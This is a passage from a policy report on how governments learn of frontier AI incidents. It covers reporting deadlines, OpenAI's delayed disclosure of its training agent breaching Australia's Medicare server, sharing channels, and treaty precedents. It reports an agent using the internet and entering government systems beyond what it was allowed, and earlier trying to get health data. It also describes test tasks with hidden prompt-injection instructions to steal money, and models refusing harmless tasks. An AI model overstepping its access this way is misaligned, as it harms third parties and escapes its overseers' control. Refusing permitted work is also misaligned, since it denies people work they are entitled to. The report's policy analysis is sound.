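| SB 53: imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction |
| Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
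| Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| Code: death | 10 days | Same |
| Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days | Same |

New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours where California allows 15 days.

SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A deadline that ran from the incident would be impossible to meet if nobody had noticed it. But starting at discovery means that a developer with poor monitoring can take months to find an incident without missing a deadline. Under either rule, the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare incident would not count toward its deadline.

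Neither set of rules names the affected country's government as a recipient. The Code's "national authorities" are those of EU member states, so France might receive a report that Australia would not. SB 53's 24-hour rule comes closest to covering a foreign government, because an Australian police force has jurisdiction over a threat to life in Australia. But the authority must be appropriate "as required by law", and a developer could argue that no law required it to tell the Australian police.

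### The deadlines applied to Medicare

OpenAI probably would not have had to report the incident under SB 53. A critical safety incident has to involve death or bodily injury from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and nobody has reported an injury. If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to an emergency office in California by August 27, 15 days after recording it.

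The Code's five-day limit fits the facts better, since an agent entering a government server is a cybersecurity breach. Under that limit, OpenAI would have had to report by August 17, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. OpenAI could argue that the breach wasn't "serious", since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor. It could also argue that the Code doesn't cover an unreleased model that affected nothing in Europe. If the Code did apply, OpenAI would have sent the report to Brussels.

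So even a developer that met every deadline could have left Australia uninformed. The AI Office or California could have passed the news on, but neither set of rules requires them to. The US federal government would have owed Australia a warning under the Corfu Channel principle only if it knew of the danger, and SB 53's 15-day rule does not require a developer to tell it. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to give notice.

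### An early warning or a full account

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. That is reasonable, because first accounts of an incident are often wrong, and an agency that receives a vague warning may needlessly shut down a service people rely on. Recipients would also struggle to pick out the serious incidents if OpenAI passed on every suspicion. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, according to Information Age, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more.

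In the Medicare case, though, waiting left a flaw open that other attackers could have used. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between detecting a software vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. Even if 10 hours is far too low, 29 days is a long time. OpenAI's eventual email was short. In it, the company described what the model had done on the server, said the review had found no evidence of access to personal information, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email.

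In an August email, OpenAI might have had to say that it did not yet know whether the agent had reached patient records. This would have worried officials more, but they could have started closing the flaw and checking their own logs. OpenAI could have sent the reassurance about patients later. A mistaken warning about a pathogen would do more harm, because a health ministry might close laboratories or restrict travel before anyone had confirmed it. Even in that case, a private call to a specialist who can help check the evidence seems better than a month of silence.

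The Code already splits incident reporting into stages. A signatory's first report gives the facts to the best of its knowledge. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A foreign government could ask for the same sequence without asking for the developer's full analysis on the first day.

A company can tell a government about an incident before telling the public. The released documents show that Australian staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A short private period would let an agency fix the flaw first, but the law would need to cap that period because both the company and an embarrassed government might want to prolong it.

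### What OpenAI changed

Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and that it would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. OpenAI also promised that notice would reach several parts of a government. Its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical counterparts, which Kwon called "not good enough". Nuclear and health treaties deal with this problem by having each country name a contact point in advance. The United States and China agreed in September to set up an AI incident channel between them, but this would not help Australia.

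OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitoring new training more closely, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon said that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. This is one case, described by a company that had good reason to show improvement at the hearing, but it suggests that better monitoring can shorten the part of the delay that legal deadlines don't cover.

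### What Australia plans to require

The parliamentary committee gave Albanese its early advice on October 12. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Such an expert could have told the government in August, if the posting allowed it.

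On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government published the recommendations but not the findings, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Australians therefore don't know what their government concluded about a disclosure it called inadequate.

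Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article published on a small incident-tracking site, quotes the main proposals. The third recommendation is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that includes misaligned behaviour as well as agents' cyber incidents. That scope is much wider than SB 53's definition and would probably have covered the Medicare case. The eighth recommendation is to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

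The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose "significant penalties". It has said that companies must notify it of incidents "rapidly", but has not defined an incident or set a deadline in hours, as the law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The duties would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. A developer with no business there might not have to notify the government, even if its agent broke into the same portal.

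The parliamentary committee then published a final report with 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for incident reports. Labs that train offshore could meet the proposed requirement for independent evaluation through the network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Australia would then not need to place its own staff in San Francisco, but it would depend on other governments' institutes having access and being free to share their findings.

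The committee also wants to bar regulators from using the information in a required report to penalise the company that sent it. Companies would then have less reason to hide incidents, but enforcement could become difficult when the report is the only evidence. Regulators could still investigate independently, though in a case like Medicare they might not know where to look without the report. A separate penalty for late reporting would keep some pressure on companies without punishing them for what they disclose.

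Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said after the Hugging Face attack that Australia was relying on OpenAI's "goodwill" to learn what was happening (SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*). In November he called for criminal liability for the people who run AI companies, because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked instead who would investigate and how the government would know they were capable.

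British MPs want reporting to start earlier still. A House of Commons committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The OpenAI agent had a near miss in June, when it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body before it turned to Medicare. If OpenAI had been monitoring its agents in real time, a report of that first attempt could have warned Australia before the breach.

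## Channels for sharing AI safety information today

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach reached Australia through an inbox for tips from the public. In a standing channel, the parties settle in advance who sends what to whom. Four such channels exist for AI safety information, at least on paper, and governments have announced a fifth:

- a network of national AI institutes;
- an agreement among developers in the Frontier Model Forum;
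- a questionnaire that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs for the G7;
- Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which lets EU authorities share confidential information with regulators elsewhere;
- an incident channel between the United States and China.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they pass on | Confidentiality | Binding? | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU | Test methods and joint results | Each member decides what to share | No | China, India and most other countries |
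| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six companies, all American or American-owned | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Secret, with limits on use | Voluntary | Governments, other developers and the public |
| Hiroshima questionnaire | Companies that volunteer | Answers about their safety practices | None, as the answers are public | No | Nobody, as a reader |
| Article 78 | EU authorities and approved foreign regulators | Potentially Model Reports | An agreement must guarantee it | No duty to share | Every country without an agreement |
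| US–China channel | Two governments | Notices of serious incidents | Not published | Political promise | Every other country |

### The national institutes

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American government hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in late 2025. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became the network's coordinator.

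*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that members committed at the founding meeting to sharing research findings, results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". That wording leaves each institute free to withhold a result.

The network's joint publications are mostly about evaluation methods. It finished its first best-practice guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. In a separate post, Canada's institute argued for disclosing an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding jailbreak details and test sets on weapons and hacking.

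Kenya's membership gives the ministry in Nairobi colleagues who know how evaluators test models. It does not entitle Kenya to an unredacted risk report.

### The latest joint test

The network has published three joint tests. The latest, from July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on the test in full in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

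For the first strand, the institutes translated 156 tasks from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Hindi and Farsi. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In a third group, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for example by posting text that contained a password. Singapore ran two models on the tasks with simulated tools. Two other models judged the results, and human annotators then made their own assessments.

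The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These figures partly measure incompetence, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in the carelessness group, if it could not use the tools. In English, models failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Overall results were slightly better in English, but only because the larger model did better in it.

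The findings on the AI judges matter more for a country that wants to run its own tests. One judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When the judges disagreed with the annotators, they were usually too lenient, and in one case they treated an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A Kenyan agency that relied on automated scoring in Kiswahili could therefore conclude that an agent was safer than it is.

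The results come from a single run, and Seah and colleagues present them as lessons about testing. The earlier ten-language exercise named its models, but Seah and colleagues don't, so an official in Nairobi cannot tell whether her hospitals use either model.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise, but the records show no case in which it ran a model. They show no such case for Canada either, so money alone does not explain the division of work. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power.

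The United States did not take part in the 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. The network's most visible joint work therefore predates every model involved in the 2026 disputes.

### What companies tell one another

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models (including jailbreaks), threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. A recipient may use the information only for safety and security, for example to strengthen its filters or design better tests.

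Companies could share with each other the details they cut from public documents. If OpenAI found a phrasing that got past its biological filters, it could send that phrasing to Anthropic, which could check its own filters the same day. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchanges helped.

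The agreement does not include governments. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first and is exploring how to share with governments. For now, foreign governments benefit only indirectly, when one company fixes a flaw that another company found.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief distinguishes incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it, from information sharing and incident reporting. The Forum warns that a duty to report does not give the recipient the ability to act. Services Australia's unread inbox supports that point.

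The brief is less convincing on near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, because too many compulsory reports could make the serious ones easier to miss. But foreign governments are not part of the voluntary channel, so Australia would not have heard of the agent's failed attempt on another health body before the Medicare breach. The Forum's members would also have to comply with any wider reporting duty, which gives them an interest in keeping the requirements narrow.

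### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process after that year's summit. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and that April published the first reports, from 20 organisations including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Each organisation answers the same questions on subjects such as how it identifies risks, protects its models and handles incidents. This makes the answers easier to compare than safety frameworks, which each company organises in its own way. Anyone can read the answers, including people who are not citizens of a G7 or OECD country.

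The reports describe a company's general practices rather than a particular model. A reader would learn that Anthropic tests for biological risks, but would need the system card to learn that it treats Opus 5.5 as having crossed a weapons threshold. The OECD does not verify the answers, and a company can decline to take part without penalty.

### Confidential exchange under the AI Act

The AI Act's confidentiality rules, in Article 78, allow the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators "where necessary". The two sides must have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and the exchange must comply with relevant international and trade agreements.

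An exchange with the EU's AI Office could be the most valuable channel for a country such as Kenya. The Office holds the fullest documents that any government outside the United States is known to receive by legal right, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act does not require the developer's consent for an exchange. Kenya would still get only what the Office has, and American secrecy and export rules could block some passages.

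No agreement for exchanging frontier developers' files under Article 78 is publicly known. In November 2024 the Commission signed an AI safety arrangement with Singapore that covers information exchange, but nothing published shows that it allows the AI Office to hand over a Model Report. To receive one, a country would probably need its own confidentiality rules, secure storage and a body that counts as a regulatory authority. Many AI institutes are research or testing bodies, so they might not qualify.

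Under the article, confidentiality also does not affect the authorities' rights and duties concerning warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". The drafters may have meant only cooperation within the EU. A broader reading would allow the AI Office to warn Kenya of an urgent danger before the two had signed any agreement, but would not require the office to do so.

### Washington and Beijing

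The United States and China announced their incident channel after President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The two countries also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. The sentences on the channel don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

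The United States and China were still setting up their direct channel on AI in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an account by the Azerbaijani agency Report based on the official text of his speech. He also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release. On November 19, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that they would settle the details in the coming days.

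Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, does not mention the incident channel. The presidents therefore discussed AI by the November deadline, but there is no public sign that the channel works or that officials held a separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

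Even with a working channel, governments would lack information to share. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese government has wide powers over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the US government could warn China only after the developer had found the breach and chosen to report it. In the Medicare case, this took months.

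The arrangement does not include third countries. If an incident affected Kenya as well as China, Kenya would depend on one of the two governments, or the developer, to pass on the warning.

### What reaches everyone else

Most governments belong to none of these groups and have to rely on public assessments. The broadest is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate expert advisers. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

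The report gives officials an independent account of which risks have strong evidence behind them and where experts disagree, which no developer's document offers. But it mainly summarises public material. For the newest models, much of that material comes from the developers' own system cards, and the report's writers cannot require a company to share passages it has cut. The 2026 edition also appeared two months before Anthropic unveiled Mythos, so a ministry that relied on it would have needed another source for the model that dominated the year.

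In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. They serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research each year, leaving out military uses. The Dialogue is a meeting where all UN member states can discuss that research, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

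Kenya has the same right to speak in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as the United States. However, the General Assembly gave neither the dialogue nor the UN's scientific panel on AI the power to obtain documents from companies or governments, so the panel depends on published evidence, much as the International AI Safety Report does. If developers published less, the panel and the report would have less to pass on. Both are also too slow for urgent warnings, since a yearly report cannot help a hospital patch its software this week.

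Some governments and scientists want more. In September 2026, more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing before release, incident reporting and perhaps a new international institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the testing but doubts that a new institution is needed. He prefers many capable bodies linked by common standards, because governments now risk depending on companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies.

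In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international registry of serious incidents that would eventually become public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Such a registry would help countries outside the existing circles more than another annual report. But American developers would probably have to contribute for it to be useful, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "globalist" regulation of AI.

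### Who should receive what

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose dividing safety information by recipient:

| Information | Governments | Other developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, architecture, computing power and planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Risk assessments, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
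| Safeguards and internal risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For instance, a new way to make a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a product improvement.

The scheme calls for government recipients that can keep secrets, understand the material, have the authority to act on it and remain impartial. Its examples of such recipients are all American or British. Kenya might lack enough technical staff, or legal authority over a developer in California, although it would not need that authority to act on a warning. A Kenyan virologist might qualify to receive the risk findings as an independent expert even if her health ministry did not.

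Thurnherr asks what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network. She judges each kind of information by whether the institute would lose the companies' trust by sharing it, and whether a leak would help a rival or criminal.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep back for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluating models and managing risk | Test results, once the model is on the market | Test results before release |
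| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of an incident | Risk estimates and forecasts of capabilities | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |
| Lessons on running an institute | Preliminary research | Model weights and trade secrets |

The network's published work fits mostly in the left-hand column. The material Kenya would want before a release is in the right-hand column, where Thurnherr recommends at most sharing with particular trusted allies. She reasons from the two institutes' interests and recognises that her argument depends on their need for the companies' goodwill. If British law required developers to hand over test results, AISI would have less to lose by sharing them. The White House temporarily blocked AISI's access in 2026, which showed a further risk of sharing that she did not list. An institute might also share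 less to avoid upsetting the developers' home government.

Sharing of safeguard test results after a model's launch could improve the most. Once a model is on sale, an attacker can probe it directly, so a summary of how well its safeguards held gives away less than it would have before launch. Institutes could agree to send every member such a summary within a fixed number of days, leaving out the methods that defeated the safeguards.

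### Sharing with rivals

Critics object that sharing safety information with a rival helps it build stronger models. This is a reasonable concern for unpublished material, but it can't apply to a published system card, which Beijing can already read.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides the objection to joint safety research into four risks. The research could make everyone's models more capable, or help the weaker side catch up. It could expose secrets, since testing a model for weapons knowledge draws on what a state knows about weapons. It could give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software that both use.

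One comparison of four research areas finds that two may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. These are verification, which means checking that another party is keeping its commitments about AI, and shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for handling AI safely. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs could be explained without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

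Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later work, so the safest topics may not be the most useful. They also study joint research rather than warnings. But Washington and Beijing could still use the four risks they identify to design an incident notice. The notice could state which systems an agent had entered, when, and whether it was still active, because the other side needs this information to defend itself. It could leave out how the developer trained the agent and the test questions that revealed its abilities. If the agent had used a previously unknown software flaw, the notice would have to identify the flaw so that the recipient could patch it, but the recipient could also use it against others. Sending the details to the software's manufacturer first would reduce that danger but cause some delay.

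## How other fields share information on risks with no fixed site

Governments have exchanged information about dangerous activities for decades, sometimes with rivals. Their most detailed procedures cover risks from one known place, such as the Cattenom power station. Epidemics, genetically modified crops and biological weapons resemble AI more closely, because nobody can list in advance which countries they will affect.

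### The Espoo procedure

The Espoo Convention took effect in 1997 and had 43 parties by July 2009, according to UNECE's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention*. It applies to listed types of project, such as nuclear reactors and oil refineries. The treaty text, UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), sets out these steps:

1. The government of the country where the project would stand notifies any party that it thinks the project may affect, no later than it informs its own public.
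2. The notified government replies within a stated time and indicates whether it wants to take part.
3. The first government sends the environmental assessment. Both governments distribute it in the areas likely to be affected and collect the public's comments.
4. The governments consult on ways to reduce the harm, and may also discuss not building at all.
5. The first government takes the comments into account and sends the other its final decision with reasons.

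People abroad must get an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of people at home. No frontier AI law offers foreigners anything like this.

A government that receives no notice can ask for information. If the two governments disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can take the question to an inquiry commission. Romania did this over a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging in the Danube delta, and in 2006 the commission found that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border.

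The procedure fails for AI at the first step. If a government can't say which countries a model may affect, it doesn't know whom to notify or consult, or where to distribute the assessment. The treaty also leaves out impacts "exclusively of a global nature" and covers only projects that need a public authority's decision. American law requires no such decision before a model's release, so even a foreign government that knew its country was at risk would have no approval process to join.

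### Disease outbreaks

Under the International Health Regulations, a government doesn't have to work out whom an outbreak will affect. It tells the World Health Organization (WHO), and WHO decides when to tell others. The text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) has officials ask four questions about an event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
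- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. It must also report any case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, without applying this test. An event can count as serious even if few or no people have fallen ill yet.

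*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify WHO. According to the article, local delays are likely to matter more, because neither period starts until a local clinic has reported the event.

WHO can also act on reports from journalists, scientists or other governments. It asks the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

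WHO generally may not share with other countries what a government has notified until one of several conditions holds. For example, it may do so once it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease has spread across borders, or found that the government can't contain the outbreak. It must consult that government first. If a government turns down WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO "should" now tell other countries, which is slightly stronger than the "may" used before the 2024 amendments. According to WHO, the amended text has been current since September 19, 2025, but the United States, home to most frontier developers, rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026.

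WHO publishes some of what it learns in its Disease Outbreak News, which carried 2,789 reports between 1996 and 2019. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* describes it as WHO's only official public record of outbreaks.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic showed that public reports can alert WHO to an outbreak, but also that the rest of the alert system was weak. WHO first learned of the cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, from a notice on the city health commission's website and a media report, according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021). Delays in local reporting set back the global response by several weeks, according to *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. An independent panel called the alert system "too slow—and too meek", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

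South Africa reported the Omicron variant much more quickly. It notified WHO on November 24, 2021, of a strain first confirmed in a sample from November 9, according to the review article *COVID-19*. Many rich countries immediately banned travel from southern Africa, and tourism there suffered badly, according to *The End of the Beginning*. Britain, the first to impose a ban, lifted it on December 15, when Omicron was already the dominant strain there. Critics feared the bans would make other countries less willing to report in future, according to *Omicron*.

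WHO's members can get away with breaking almost any of the regulations. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that more than 30% of governments went against WHO's travel recommendations during an earlier Ebola outbreak. A government that warned others about a dangerous AI model would face a similar problem, since those governments might respond by banning its companies' products.

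The regulations apply to disease of any origin, so they would cover an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. They probably would not cover a finding that the model could help start one, because the drafters had outbreaks and contamination in mind, and the test begins with events that a disease surveillance system has detected. A lawyer could try to argue that a model's release counts as an event, since the definition includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease".

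### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until April 28, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty on early warning, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

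The duty to warn arises when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety. It covers accidents at private companies as well as public ones. The treaty also covers risks that move, such as fuel in transit, reactors "wherever located" and radioactive power sources on satellites, which could come down almost anywhere.

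A government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the release may physically affect. It can notify those countries directly or through the agency. The IAEA then informs every party to the treaty, every IAEA member, and any other country at risk. This fixes the step that fails under Espoo, because the IAEA will warn any affected country that the government overlooks.

The notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The government then sends details such as the probable cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, and the protective measures it has taken or planned. It is required to send only what it knows at that stage, and it adds more later. Recipients may use the details freely unless the sender gave them in confidence. Every country must keep a contact point open around the clock.

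The treaty has no procedure for checking whether a country has hidden an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. French specialists traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, and later research pointed to Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government notified the IAEA of one. The levels over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a government that accepted responsibility could have argued that it had no duty to warn.

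Still, other countries knew something had happened because they could measure the radiation. They have no comparable instrument for AI. Australia's own systems did not alert it to OpenAI's agent, and no monitoring station can detect that a model in a Californian data centre has become able to design a pathogen.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece first published by Forbes, proposes that developers report serious AI incidents within about 72 hours, and argues that this would match practice in nuclear power and public health. The figure roughly matches public health practice if one adds the 48 hours for assessment to the 24 for notification. The nuclear treaty is stricter because it requires notification "forthwith".

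### Modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, governs trade in living organisms modified with modern biotechnology, such as genetically engineered seeds. Before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, the exporter or its government must notify the importing country in writing. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to decide, and a failure to reply does not count as consent. It can also require the exporter to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it.

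Grain for food, feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure. If such a crop may be exported, a government that approves it for use at home must announce the approval within 15 days on the Biosafety Clearing-House, a public website for all countries.

The exporter can ask the importing country to keep business secrets confidential, but Article 21 lists four things that can never be confidential:

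- the name and address of whoever sent the notification;
- a general description of the organism;
- a summary of the risk assessment;
- any methods and plans for responding to an emergency.

This list is the best existing model for a minimum set of information that AI developers could not redact. A company could keep secret how it modified the plant, but people in any country could read why it thought the plant was safe.

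The protocol's consent procedure would be harder to apply to AI. A customer in Nairobi can use a model on a server in Oregon without any shipment for a border inspector to check. If Kenya refused a model, it would also be protected only from misuse by its own residents, whereas a seed does most of its harm near where a farmer plants it.

Article 17 covers escapes. If a government learns of a release on its territory, and the organism may cross a border and cause significant harm, it must notify the clearing-house and the countries that may be affected. Foreign governments need similar notice when an AI agent escapes from a test.

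The United States has never joined the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. In May 2013 its agriculture department announced that unapproved herbicide-resistant wheat had been found on a farm in Oregon, years after Monsanto stopped its trials of such wheat. Japan and South Korea, which learned of the discovery from this public announcement, suspended purchases of some American wheat. The United States had no duty under Article 17 to notify them. It might have denied having that duty even as a member, because the department considered the wheat safe to eat. But the case shows that a treaty guarantees little if the leading producer stays outside it, as the United States might with a treaty on AI.

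### Declarations on biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations to reduce suspicion of one another. They expanded the declarations in 1991. Each declaration is due on April 15 and covers high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons programmes.

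A small UN office in Geneva collects the declarations. Governments can write them in any of the UN's six official languages, and the office does not routinely translate them, so an official in Mozambique might have to read one in Russian. Some governments let the office publish their declarations, while others restrict them to fellow members. Only in recent years have more than half the members submitted one.

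Nobody checks the answers. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system, but the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 while running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. The forms it shared with other governments left the programme out. Russia acknowledged in its 1992 declaration that the Soviet Union had had an offensive programme.

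Yearly declarations would be too infrequent to keep up with new AI models. They might be useful for facts that change more slowly, such as which companies in a country have trained frontier models and which ministry supervises them, so that a foreign government would know whom to contact.

### Medicines regulators

Drug companies give regulators far more than they publish, including raw trial data and manufacturing methods. Regulators can read parts of one another's files under confidentiality arrangements. Two agencies usually sign these, rather than heads of state. The US Food and Drug Administration and European regulators have had one since 2003.

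American rules require a foreign medicines regulator to state in writing that it has the legal power to protect shared information and to promise not to disclose it without permission. The American regulator generally needs the company's written consent to share trade secrets, except in some inspection findings. The foreign regulator can then ask about a particular medicine and receive an unpublished assessment or inspection report.

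From December 2020, the European Medicines Agency let experts from Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and WHO follow its reviews of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments under confidentiality agreements. The experts could question the same evidence while a review was under way, but their agencies still made their own decisions.

WHO offers something similar to countries with smaller regulators, including Kenya. Once WHO has assessed a medicine, it shares its full reports in confidence with a national regulator if the manufacturer agrees. The regulator aims to decide on the medicine within 90 days. The 2024 amendments to the health regulations also require WHO to share a manufacturer's file on a product needed in an international health emergency. WHO must do so within 30 days of a country's request, if the manufacturer has consented.

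The arrangement between drug regulators is the most promising precedent for sharing confidential AI risk documentation, because a small agency can build on a larger one's work without repeating every test. But it depends on the company's cooperation. A drug company consents because it wants to sell in the country, while a frontier AI developer may have little interest in a market such as Kenya's.

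### The five compared

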